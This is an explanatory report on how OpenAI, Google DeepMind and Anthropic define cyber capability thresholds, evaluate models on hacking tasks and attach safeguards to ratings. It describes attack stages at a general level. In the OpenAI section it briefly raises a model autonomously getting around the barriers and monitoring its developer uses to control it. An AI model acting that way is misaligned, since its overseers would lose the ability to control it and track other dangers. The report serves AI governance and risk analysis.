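# How frontier AI developers' cyber capability thresholds describe operational danger

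## What a cyber capability threshold is

A cyber capability threshold is a written description of something an AI model can do, or help a person do, to attack computer systems. The companies that build the most advanced models, known as frontier developers, write these descriptions into their safety policies ahead of time. If a company later judges that one of its models fits the description, it is supposed to add safeguards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publish policies of this general kind and test their models on hacking tasks.

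In June 2025 Google reported that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, but not the danger level itself. An official responsible for computer security at a group of public hospitals could not tell from this whether to expect more attacks or more skilful ones, or whether the news was about Gemini, criminals or Google's testing programme. She would first need to know how a company turns a concern about hackers into a statement about a model.

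### The three policies

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and a developer first piloted it in September of that year, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR later counted twelve developers with a published policy.

The first of these policies was Anthropic's, dated 19 September 2023. The current version, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a trial version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Its latest published version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, and covers capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan,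 King and Dafoe, 2024) presented Google's policy on 17 May 2024 as a set of protocols for spotting dangerous capabilities early. Google's policy reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026.

OpenAI may soon replace the current version of its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version was in preparation, but two weeks later OpenAI still used the existing one to rate its Astra model. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

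Developers revise their frameworks, so anyone comparing a rating from one year with a rating from the next has to check first that the threshold stayed the same. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page dates version 2.0 to February 2025 and version 3.0 to September 2025, so the Gemini 2.5 Pro statement belongs to version 2.0. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 alone.

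### How an attack unfolds

A serious cyberattack is a sequence of steps, called an attack chain or kill chain, and the attacker usually needs all of them to work. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) follows the chain from reconnaissance to "action on objectives".

An extortion attack on one of the official's hospitals begins with reconnaissance, in which the attackers collect staff names and email addresses and look for hospital machines reachable from the internet. To get in, they may trick an employee into giving up a password (phishing) or exploit a flaw in the hospital's software. The first machine they control is rarely the one they want, so they acquire wider permissions and move from computer to computer across the network. Meanwhile, they try to hide from the hospital's monitoring (evasion) and make sure they can get back in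 after a restart or a password change (persistence). Finally, they copy the patient records, encrypt the originals and demand money.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program or its settings that lets somebody do what the owner never intended. An exploit is the working code or procedure that takes advantage of it. Many vulnerabilities do no more than crash a program, and turning one into reliable control of a machine can take an expert much more work. Once the software's maker learns of a vulnerability, it can issue a correction, called a patch, but owners install patches at their own pace, and attackers exploit the systems of those who are slow. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists and even a diligent owner is exposed. This is why zero-days are prominent in the safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies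 belong, found that nearly every member treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker of danger. However, many damaging attacks involve no zero-day, because a stolen password can be enough.

Because the steps depend on one another, help with one step can matter a great deal or hardly at all. An attacker who already writes good phishing e-mails gains little from a model that writes them slightly better. To find out where help would matter, Flynn and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from 20 countries. They sorted the patterns into seven typical kinds of attack and looked for bottlenecks, the stages at which AI could sharply change the resources an attack usually requires.

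### From threat model to safeguard

The reasoning in these policies starts with a threat model, which describes who attacks what, and how. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers state their assumptions openly, including the attacker's skill, tools and money, and then write concrete scenarios that specify the target, the technique, the stages and the likely damage. Past disasters help developers write these scenarios, and one of the Forum's examples is NotPetya, the malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017.

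The thresholds mostly describe two scenarios. In one, a person with little training uses a model to carry out an attack that used to require an expert. The improvement over what that person could have done without the model is called uplift. In the other, the model conducts an entire attack with no human directing it. The choice of scenario affects testing, because measuring uplift properly requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not, whereas a tester interested in autonomous attacks can run the model against a target and observe it. The Forum also notes that the policies generally contain little about highly skilled and well-funded groups, such as those working for states, although these may be able to do the greatest harm.

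The developer derives the threshold from the threat model. Dragan and colleagues describe how Google does this: it traces the paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then determines the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in that harm. Google calls this minimum a critical capability level, which is the "danger level" in the Gemini statement.

The companies' reports repeatedly describe two kinds of test, capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges and cyber ranges. CTF challenges come from hacking competitions, where organisers hide a string of characters, the flag, behind a deliberately built weakness, and contestants prove success by producing the string. Each challenge is cheap to run and easy to mark, but it usually covers a single skill, such as breaking a weak cipher or finding a hole in a website. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, sometimes with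 defences. Testers use it to see whether a model can get from the first foothold to the final objective. A range is closer to the hospital attack than a CTF challenge is, but it costs more to build.

Flynn and colleagues found that existing evaluations often neglected evasion and persistence, which are important because they can turn a break-in into a lasting compromise. Partly for that reason, they assembled 50 challenges covering areas such as intelligence gathering, exploitation of vulnerabilities and malware development.

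Because a model may improve between one full round of tests and the next, Google also sets an early-warning mark, called the alert threshold, below the critical capability level. It treats a model that passes this threshold as one that may reach the critical capability level before the next round. Under the 2024 version of the policy, Google would start a mitigation plan once a model passed the early-warning tests.

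Next, the developer officially rates whether the model has met the threshold. No formula converts test scores into ratings. The Frontier Model Forum lists among its open questions how much evidence a developer needs before it declares a threshold crossed, and how test performance translates into risk. It also acknowledges that because thresholds use words such as "significant", developers must decide for themselves how much uplift is too much. Anthropic faced the same difficulty with a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said in the same announcement that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Each company also has an interest in the result because it rates its own models. Outside testers often contribute evidence, but they do not decide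 the rating.

The policy attaches safeguards to a rating. Some protect the model from theft, especially its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could run without any restrictions. Others limit what users can do with the model, for example by blocking dangerous requests or reserving the strongest functions for vetted customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that further evidence led the company to give Astra a more severe rating, and then sets out the stronger safeguards that rating requires.

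Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows the same order. Its cybersecurity chapter starts with threat models, then covers the assessment against the critical capability level, outside testing, and conclusions. A later chapter covers safeguards against misuse. Anthropic fits the pattern least well because its current policy sets no fixed threshold for cyberattacks, though it does set thresholds for other dangers.

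### Score, capability, risk and harm

Much of the confusion about cyber ratings comes from treating four different things as one. If a model solves 40 of 50 hacking challenges, the 40 is a test score. It measures how the model did on those challenges, on that day, with the tools and number of attempts the testers allowed.

A capability is what the model can do, including in situations that nobody has tested. The score is evidence of that capability, but it may be too low if the testers did not elicit the model's full ability. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, though it thought a serious underestimate unlikely. The score may also overstate how well the model would perform in a real attack. A contestant in a CTF challenge knows that there is a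 weakness to find, whereas a hospital network may have none within reach, and a clumsy search may alert its defenders.

The risk a model poses depends on its capability, but also on who can use it, whether any of them want to do damage, and how well the target is defended. The last three can change while the model stays the same. A hospital is at less risk from a model that only its developer's staff can use than from the same model on sale to everyone, and the risk falls again if the hospital installs its patches. Capability can also help the hospital, because a model that finds vulnerabilities will find them for the people who repair them too. Anthropic's policy separates risk from capability by calling for regular Risk Reports that go beyond a model's capabilities and estimate the danger that remains once the company's safeguards are in place.

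Harm is what actually happens, such as encrypted records, cancelled operations and ransoms. A model can pose a high risk for months without any harm following. Harm can also involve models below a threshold, since criminals do not wait for a model to reach one before they try it. In April 2025, Flynn and colleagues concluded that the models of the day were unlikely on their own to give attackers breakthrough capabilities, although they knew of 12,000 real attempts to use AI in attacks. These findings are consistent because criminals can try to use a model even if it adds little to what they can already do.

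A threshold describes a capability that a developer has chosen because of a risk. The Frontier Model Forum compares this approach with other options. The computing power used to train a model is the easiest to measure, but more of it does not always mean more danger. A threshold based directly on risk, such as a certain probability of a certain amount of damage, would address what people care about, but nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably. A developer could also specify a harmful outcome and assess how far the model contributes to it, though this requires realistic scenarios that are hard to construct. Most developers have settled on capability as a compromise because it is a better guide to danger than computing power and easier to test than risk.

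This compromise has drawbacks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its levels for a model without additional mitigations, so a model can reach a level even though the version on sale, with its safeguards, is considerably less dangerous. The risk can also change over time. Defenders fix old vulnerabilities, new ones appear, and the Forum expects some of what counts as an advanced capability today to become ordinary defensive practice. A threshold that marked a grave risk when the developer set it may therefore mark a smaller or larger one two years later.

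Google reported that Gemini's scores had passed the alert threshold, but judged that its capability still fell short of the critical level. It did not claim that anyone had used Gemini in an attack. The hospital official can't learn from Google's sentence how exposed her own network is, because that depends on her patches, her staff and the people who might want to attack her. She can learn that Google thought Gemini might reach the critical level before the next full round of tests.

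## OpenAI's High and Critical levels: danger described as operations a model can carry out

OpenAI defines its two cyber danger levels, High and Critical, by what a model can do to a target. The definitions use phrases such as "reasonably hardened targets", so a hospital official would have to work out for herself whether her network is one. They give neither a probability of attack nor an estimate of damage to a hospital.

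### The levels and the harm behind them

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) defines the High and Critical levels in general terms that cover biology and AI self-improvement as well as cyber. A High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. A Critical capability opens a route that is new in kind and has no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deliberately set this minimum high and leaves smaller harms to its other safety work. An attack that closes one hospital for a month would fall far below the minimum, even though it would be a disaster for the hospital's patients.

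OpenAI tracks a field of capability under the framework only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible scenario reaches the floor.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
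- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it from following.

Cybersecurity is one of three fields on the list. The framework does not explain how cybersecurity met each criterion, which matters because the last two criteria are hard to reconcile with some of what OpenAI writes about the High level.

### The wording of High

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by "automating" whole operations, which OpenAI calls "end-to-end", against targets that are "reasonably hardened". It could also do it by automating the work of both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, provided that these are "operationally relevant".

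OpenAI introduces the pair with the word "including", so under a strict reading a model that removed some other bottleneck could also reach High. For instance, it might hold thousands of convincing phone conversations with help-desk staff to obtain passwords.

The definition doesn't specify whose bottleneck counts. A criminal gang may have nobody who can write an exploit, while an intelligence service may have many who can but not enough of their time. The biology entry in the same table specifies who receives the help (a "novice" with a basic technical background) and the baseline for comparison (the tools available in 2021), but the cyber entry specifies neither. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion document of May 2026, partly fills the gap. It repeats the High wording as "Tier 2" and adds that the model gives substantial uplift to "small organizations".

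The word "automating" leaves unclear how much a person may still do and how often the model has to succeed. OpenAI writes "without human intervention" into Critical but not into High, so High presumably allows some human help. An attacker who can easily try a thousand hospitals may be content with a success rate of 2%, but one who wants a particular hospital, and whose failed attempts will alert its staff, needs a much higher one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of version 2, calls the High threshold vague and also objects to "automating" because AI might massively boost human hackers before it automates anything. A team that works ten times faster with a model, but still directs every step, could fall outside both conditions OpenAI spells out.

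Whether a model can carry out an attack "end-to-end" depends on where the attack is considered to start and finish. An extortion attack on a hospital could start with choosing the victim, or with access that someone else has already obtained and sold. It could finish when the records are encrypted or when the ransom arrives. A model that needs a person at the start or finish might or might not qualify.

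The phrase "reasonably hardened" would trouble the hospital official most. Suppose her staff install most patches within a month and need a second proof of identity to log in, but one scanner runs on software its manufacturer stopped updating years ago. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that network is reasonably hardened. OpenAI could have pointed to an outside standard but cites none for the target, although an appendix to the framework cites several for the protection of OpenAI's own systems, including ISO 27001 and NIST SP 800-53, two widely used catalogues of security requirements.

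The vulnerability condition requires both discovery and exploitation, so a model that only lists suspected flaws does not meet it. "Operationally relevant" presumably excludes flaws that are useless to an attacker, such as those that merely crash a program nobody depends on. The text does not specify whether the flaw must be unknown to the software's maker (a zero-day). An old flaw that a hospital has failed to patch is highly relevant to an operation against that hospital, and finding it on the network is a kind of discovery. If such flaws count, a much less capable model can reach High than if only zero-days count.

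OpenAI leaves the interpretation of all these phrases to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and then to the company's leadership, which decides. This flexibility has some value because attack methods and defences change quickly, and a threshold of, say, ten exploits in a named browser would soon be out of date. But an outsider who reads "High" learns that OpenAI thinks the description fits, without learning how strictly OpenAI interpreted it.

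### The wording of Critical

Critical also has two alternative conditions. The first is that a model with tools can, without human intervention, find zero-days and build working exploits for them, covering "all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that a model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a high-level goal.

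The zero-day condition settles the question left open in High, since it requires unknown flaws and working exploits. Other parts are less clear. "All severity levels" is odd, because an attacker who can exploit the most serious flaws has little use for minor ones. It probably means that the range must include the most serious flaws. The framework gives no number for "many". "Critical systems" could mean those that run power stations and hospitals, or software so widely used that a flaw in it endangers everyone. OpenAI appears to accept the broader meaning, since the expert assessments in its case for rating Astra Critical concerned a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The framework also doesn't explain whether "hardened", without "reasonably", means a better-defended target than the one in High.

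The other condition is hard to interpret because of the word "novel". Most attacks recombine known techniques, and it is unclear whether a new sequence of old steps counts as a new strategy. OpenAI's note on the associated risk gives two examples of novelty, new zero-days and new methods of command and control (the channel through which attackers direct the machines they have taken over). The goal is also vague. "Steal the patient records of this hospital" specifies the victim and what to steal, while "raise money by extortion" leaves the model to choose both. The second instruction is far harder to carry out, and the framework does not specify which kind the model must be able to handle.

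The critique of version 2 described Critical as sounding "extremely high". OpenAI has since described the level in softer terms. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release, explains the level as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This wording allows a person to guide some of the steps, which "without human intervention" does not. The explanation also omits the severity levels and the word "critical". OpenAI had repeated the two original conditions in full when it announced the rating two days earlier, so the looser explanation is best read as a summary for the public.

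### What each level requires

If OpenAI rates a model High, it must secure the model against theft. It also needs safeguards against misuse before releasing the model to customers, and safeguards against misalignment, in which the model takes harmful actions nobody asked for, before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI also commits to contributing to better policies and tools for cyberdefence.

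OpenAI lists three arguments it could make to show that its protection against misuse is good enough. It could show that users cannot get the dangerous help from the model, even with tricks designed to defeat its refusals. It could also show that monitoring would catch them before the harm reached an unacceptable scale, or that only trusted people have access. OpenAI offers the supporting measures, from identity checks to human review of suspicious requests, as examples, not requirements. For misalignment, one permitted argument is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. That argument would be hard to make for a model rated High because it can automate entire cyber operations.

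OpenAI can lower these requirements if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. It would have to publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The table's only requirement for Critical is that OpenAI "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying them is enough to meet this requirement, but OpenAI says elsewhere in the framework that a Critical model also needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. Version 2 contains no Critical standard, since its appendix covers only High. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

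OpenAI did not manage this in time. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run resumed on 28 August, and the Critical rating came on 1 September, still under version 2.

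Whether OpenAI complied with the halt clause depends on how one reads it. The clause applies at the Critical level, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had reached that level until September. By then it had described the protections needed against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model, and it had stopped work that fell short of them. But the framework also calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, and a description of one model's protections is not obviously the general standard that the clause refers to. The pauses were expensive, by OpenAI's account, but narrower than most readers would expect from the words "halt further development".

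### From capability to severe harm

Version 2 lists the associated risk of severe harm beside each threshold. For High, OpenAI writes that removing bottlenecks may upset the balance between attack and defence by automating existing cyberattacks and increasing their volume. This describes an increase in the kinds of attack that already happen, and it is fair to ask whether such an increase could kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

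The best argument that automated attacks could cause severe harm starts with their combined damage. If an extortion attack on a hospital does $10 million of damage, 20,000 such attacks do $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean. The need for skilled labour helps limit the number of serious attacks, and automation would remove that limit. Many attacks at once may also do more damage than the same attacks spread out over time, because victims rely on the same small pool of specialists to recover, and patients diverted from one hospital need another that is still working. A High capability also only has to increase the risk of severe harm, not make it likely.

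OpenAI also describes a separate way a High model could reach the floor. If the model could also carry out long sequences of actions without human direction, it might get around the barriers and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control its models. OpenAI would then be less able to track every other danger, including biological ones. This possibility is serious, but it has little to do with the volume of attacks on hospitals.

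The best argument against this view starts from OpenAI's own criteria. Twenty thousand attacks over several years are not an instantaneous harm, and they are hardly irremediable, because defenders can patch, insurers can require better security and police can make arrests. According to the outside critique of version 2, cyber misuse is also relatively low-stakes for models that stay on the developer's servers, since small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse and the developer could then withdraw the model. The framework also doesn't specify whether damage from separate attacks by unconnected criminals counts as one harm.

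In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI answers that last question for legal purposes. Its measure of harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, so losses from separate attacks are not added together. But the financial threshold is at least 200 times lower than in the Preparedness Framework, and one bad incident could reach it. OpenAI therefore uses almost the same High wording to indicate two very different amounts of harm. It acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, but a reader cannot tell from the capability alone which amount is meant.

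On balance, the associated-risk column supports the limited claim that a High model would make large losses more likely, and that these could conceivably reach the floor if many attackers gained access and defenders adapted slowly. Whether losses reach the floor depends mostly on those two conditions, neither of which is a property of the model.

The case for Critical is more direct. In OpenAI's scenario, a single actor could hack military or industrial systems, and one such attack might reach the floor. But in the risk column OpenAI assumes exploits for "all software", while the threshold requires them only for many hardened critical systems.

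### What changed from the 2023 beta

In the beta version of December 2023, OpenAI required a Critical model to find zero-days "across all software projects", and wrote that this "would" lead to catastrophe. Version 2 narrowed the threshold and changed "would" to "could", but kept "all software" in the description of the risk, which created the mismatch. The narrowing made Critical easier to reach. No model is ever likely to break every piece of software, so the old condition could hardly have served as a warning. The condition about novel strategies stayed the same.

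The beta had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. A model reached Medium if it made skilled operators more productive on key tasks, for example by saving them more than half their time. Version 2 dropped Low and Medium because OpenAI did not use them in practice. This removed the only level that was plainly about helping human hackers, leaving the gap that the outside critique identified.

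In 2023, High required high-value exploits against hardened targets, and OpenAI's example was an attack that takes over an iPhone without its owner touching anything. Proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an exploit but isn't ready for use, was enough. Version 2 requires actual exploitation, but the flaws need only be operationally relevant. It also changes the target from "hardened" to "reasonably hardened" and no longer explicitly excludes human intervention. OpenAI had called the early thresholds speculative and expected to refine them. Apart from the requirement for actual exploitation, most of the changes made High easier to meet.

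The meaning of the labels also changed. In the 2023 beta they were levels of risk, and OpenAI scored each model twice, before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if its score with safeguards was Medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that score was High or lower. Version 2 applies the labels to capability and assesses the safeguards separately, so a model rated High can still be released. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) uses "high" in the older sense, as a level of risk. By then, OpenAI's label described what a model could do and did not measure the risk that remained after safeguards.

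### The December 2025 gloss

That headline was about an OpenAI blog post, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), which describes High in different terms from the framework. According to the post, a High model can either write zero-day remote exploits that work against well-defended systems, or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites, aimed at real-world effects. A remote exploit works over a network, without prior access to the machine.

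| High requires | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Blog post, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | Proofs of concept for high-value exploits | Discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities | Working zero-day remote exploits |
| Target of the exploits | Hardened | Not stated | Well-defended |
| Operations | Entire operation, following a detailed strategy from a person | Entire operation, automated | Meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions |
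| Target of the operations | Hardened | Reasonably hardened | Enterprise or industrial |
| Human role | None during execution | Not stated | Not stated for exploits, implied for intrusions |

The blog post is stricter about exploits than version 2. For example, a model that searches the internet for hospitals with unpatched software and breaks in through flaws that the makers fixed months ago could do great damage. It would count as High under a broad reading of version 2's "operationally relevant", but it would not meet the blog post's exploit condition, because the flaws are not zero-days and the victims are not well defended. The blog post's wording is close to the zero-day condition for Critical. The main difference is that a Critical model must succeed in many critical systems and without human intervention.

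The blog post's standard for operations is looser than version 2's in the most important respect, because it requires only meaningful help rather than automation. A model that advises experienced intruders on how to stay hidden in a hospital's network for weeks, but leaves every decision to them, could be High under the post and still fall short of the automation that version 2 describes. The looser standard addresses the worry that human hackers will become much more effective before anyone can replace them. But the post doesn't give a baseline for judging whether a model helps "meaningfully".

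Even on operations, the post is stricter than Version 2 in one respect, because it requires intrusions to be complex and stealthy. That excludes a quick, noisy attack that encrypts everything within an hour, which Version 2's wording does not rule out on those grounds. The post's definition also doesn't mention scale, the idea with which the framework begins.

A model could therefore be High under either text without being High under the other. The framework should take precedence, since OpenAI has a formal procedure for amending it and the post did not claim to be an amendment. A reader of the December warning, however, had good reason to rely on the post's description of High. OpenAI might have expected its coming models to provide zero-day exploits, expert assistance or large-scale automation, and a hospital would prepare differently for each.

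### Revisions since version 2

The Frontier Governance Framework was the first document to revisit the cyber levels. In it, OpenAI named small organisations and added examples to the High wording. The examples include both long, stealthy campaigns and short, aggressive ones, so High again covers the quick, noisy attacks that the December post had left out. They also include "technical novelty" in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which moves High somewhat closer to zero-days without requiring them. The Critical wording reappears almost word for word as "Tier 3".

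Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and other outlets reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* said the reason was that models were approaching or crossing thresholds that OpenAI had largely drawn up in 2023. In its own post of 18 August, OpenAI promised only to "evolve" the framework so that it would bring together the new safeguards across training and release, and better reflect what future models can do and where they operate. OpenAI did not announce new definitions of High or Critical in the post.

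OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said that the company was working on a framework to codify this. By 18 November, when *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) appeared, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public. It also considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

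According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested late in the year that the whole industry define shared thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would be far easier to measure than whether a target is "reasonably hardened", but it tracks general ability and would be a poor measure of cyberattack ability in particular. The proposal does not amend the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to version 2 by December 2026, so the cyber definitions of April 2025 still stand, including the phrases they leave undefined.

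## Google DeepMind's critical capability level: danger described as cheaper attacks and added harm

Google DeepMind has mostly described danger by how much a model saves the attacker, whereas OpenAI describes it by the operations a model can carry out. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 policy, a model reached one of the danger levels if it made serious attacks about ten times cheaper. Since September 2025, the company has looked beyond the saving to the harm that might follow. The hospital official would find this newer definition closer to what worries her, though harder to check.

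### From amateurs to costs

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, set two critical capability levels for cyberattacks. A model would reach the autonomy level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with a "limited security posture", meaning weak defences. It would reach the enablement level if it allowed an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as ones that disrupt critical national infrastructure.

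Version 2.0 kept two levels but rewrote both in terms of cost. A model now reached the autonomy level if it could "drastically reduce the cost" of end-to-end attacks on weakly defended organisations, and full automation became one example of how it might do so. The uplift level, which replaced the enablement level, applied to a model that significantly assisted with high-impact attacks, making them cheaper by "an order of magnitude or more". Google's examples of high impact included stealing sensitive information from an organisation with strong security and causing predictable, large-scale effects on national infrastructure.

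The 2025 revision dropped amateur attackers. Google now had in mind "fairly well-resourced" attackers, who could use a model to attack critical businesses, government bodies or infrastructure for less money and therefore more often. The 2024 enablement level did not cover a criminal group that could already break into a hospital network, because the group did not need a model to do it. Under the 2025 wording, the group would count if a model made its campaigns ten times cheaper. Amateurs are harder to fit into a definition based on cost, because they cannot carry out some attacks however much they spend.

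A footnote set the baseline for the tenfold saving as the cost to attackers using the AI tools of 2024, so only further savings counted. If those tools had already halved the cost of an attack, a new model would have had to cut it to a twentieth of the original to qualify.

### One level since September 2025

In version 3.0, dated 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind replaced the pair with a single level, still called "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is now measured against a world without generative AI, so help that attackers already had from generative AI in 2024 counts towards the level. That makes the level easier to reach, but the requirement of severe harm may make it harder overall.

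Google did not explain in the framework why it removed the autonomy level. In a footnote to version 2.0, it had given reasons for dropping a separate risk category about models that acquire resources and run copies of themselves. The change log in version 3.1 gives only a date for version 3.0. In its September announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous handling. Google probably no longer considered attacks on weakly defended organisations severe enough. It had noted since 2024 that people with limited expertise could already carry them out.

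The hospital official has some reason to regret the change, because the autonomy level described victims like a hospital with old software and few security staff. An attack on such a hospital now matters for the level only if it is "high impact", and version 3.0 drops the examples that illustrated that phrase.

Version 3.1 kept the wording of the cyber level and added a glossary, which does not define severe harm. In the glossary, Google DeepMind contrasts "severe" with "significant" but gives no number of deaths or dollars for either. It uses "significant" for a new, lower set of thresholds called tracked capability levels. It created one of these for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that might evade human control. It created none for cyber but may add more levels later.

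*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the AI policy research group GovAI, criticises the missing distinction. The criticism concerns the weapons thresholds, where the lower level and the critical level differ only in those two adjectives. It applies to cyber as well, since the definition depends mostly on "severe scale" and gives no benchmark for it. Version 3.1 of the framework appears to be the latest.

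| Version | Autonomy level | Uplift level | Baseline for uplift | Recommended security for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Fully automates opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations | Enables an amateur to carry out severe attacks | Not stated | None assigned to the level |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Drastically cuts the cost of end-to-end attacks on weakly defended organisations | Makes high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper | AI tools of 2024 | Level 2 |
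| 3.0, September 2025 | None | Adds expected harm at severe scale through high-impact attacks | No generative AI | Level 2 |
| 3.1, April 2026 | None | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 | Level 2+ |

### How Google estimates the cost of an attack

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind the cost approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. This is the full paper on the 12,000 attempted uses of AI that Flynn and colleagues summarised. Advanced attacks have been limited to well-funded groups partly because some stages are slow and need rare skills. For instance, an expert can take months to find a zero-day. The researchers argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is a collapse in the cost of those stages.

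Statisticians track inflation by pricing a basket of typical goods over time, and Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the cost of cyberattacks the same way. Their basket would contain typical attacks, updated as attackers change their methods. They would give each AI model a "cost differential score" for how much it could lower the basket's total cost.

To do this, they needed to know which phases of an attack were expensive. They chose thirteen very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, NotPetya, the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's public health service. They split each attack into seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponisation (building the malicious software or exploit), delivery to the victim, exploitation, installation (gaining a lasting foothold), command and control,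 and actions on objectives.

Ten of Google's own offensive security experts then estimated how many working days and how much direct spending, on items such as hardware, a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. Each expert assessed two attacks, so seven attacks had two estimators and six had one. Experts who shared an attack read each other's reasoning and could revise their figures, while a second expert commented anonymously on the estimates for the other six. The researchers converted the working days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least a tenth of the total.

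Weaponisation was the most expensive phase, accounting for 36% of the cost on average, and was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks. Reconnaissance accounted for 19% of the cost, actions on objectives 18%, exploitation 10%, delivery 8%, command and control 6% and installation 3%.

These figures are useful but rough. A single case can dominate them. Actions on objectives cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without SolarWinds, the 2020 espionage campaign that reached its victims through a software supplier. The salary affects the dollar figures but not the shares. But the shares may be quite different for a criminal gang than for a Google expert, because the gang could buy stolen passwords in a week, while an expert starting from nothing would need a month to obtain them.

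Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a similar exercise as the basis of the company's cyber risk modelling. Google studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years, used the same seven phases and asked one or two experts about each case. It also estimated how much of each phase foreseeable AI could automate. Google uses the results to interpret its tests and to estimate how well its safeguards work, but the report omits the automation estimates.

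### A worked example of the tenfold saving

Google publishes no formula for combining these estimates, but the arithmetic they imply is simple. Let *s*ᵢ be the share of the total cost that falls in phase *i*, and *a*ᵢ the fraction of that phase's cost that AI removes. The attack then becomes cheaper by the factor

1 / Σ *s*ᵢ(1 − *a*ᵢ)

The sum is the part of the original cost that remains. Suppose an extortion attack on a group of hospitals costs the attackers $100,000 without AI. In case A, a model fully automates the three most expensive phases and leaves the others unchanged. In case B, it also halves the cost of the other phases.

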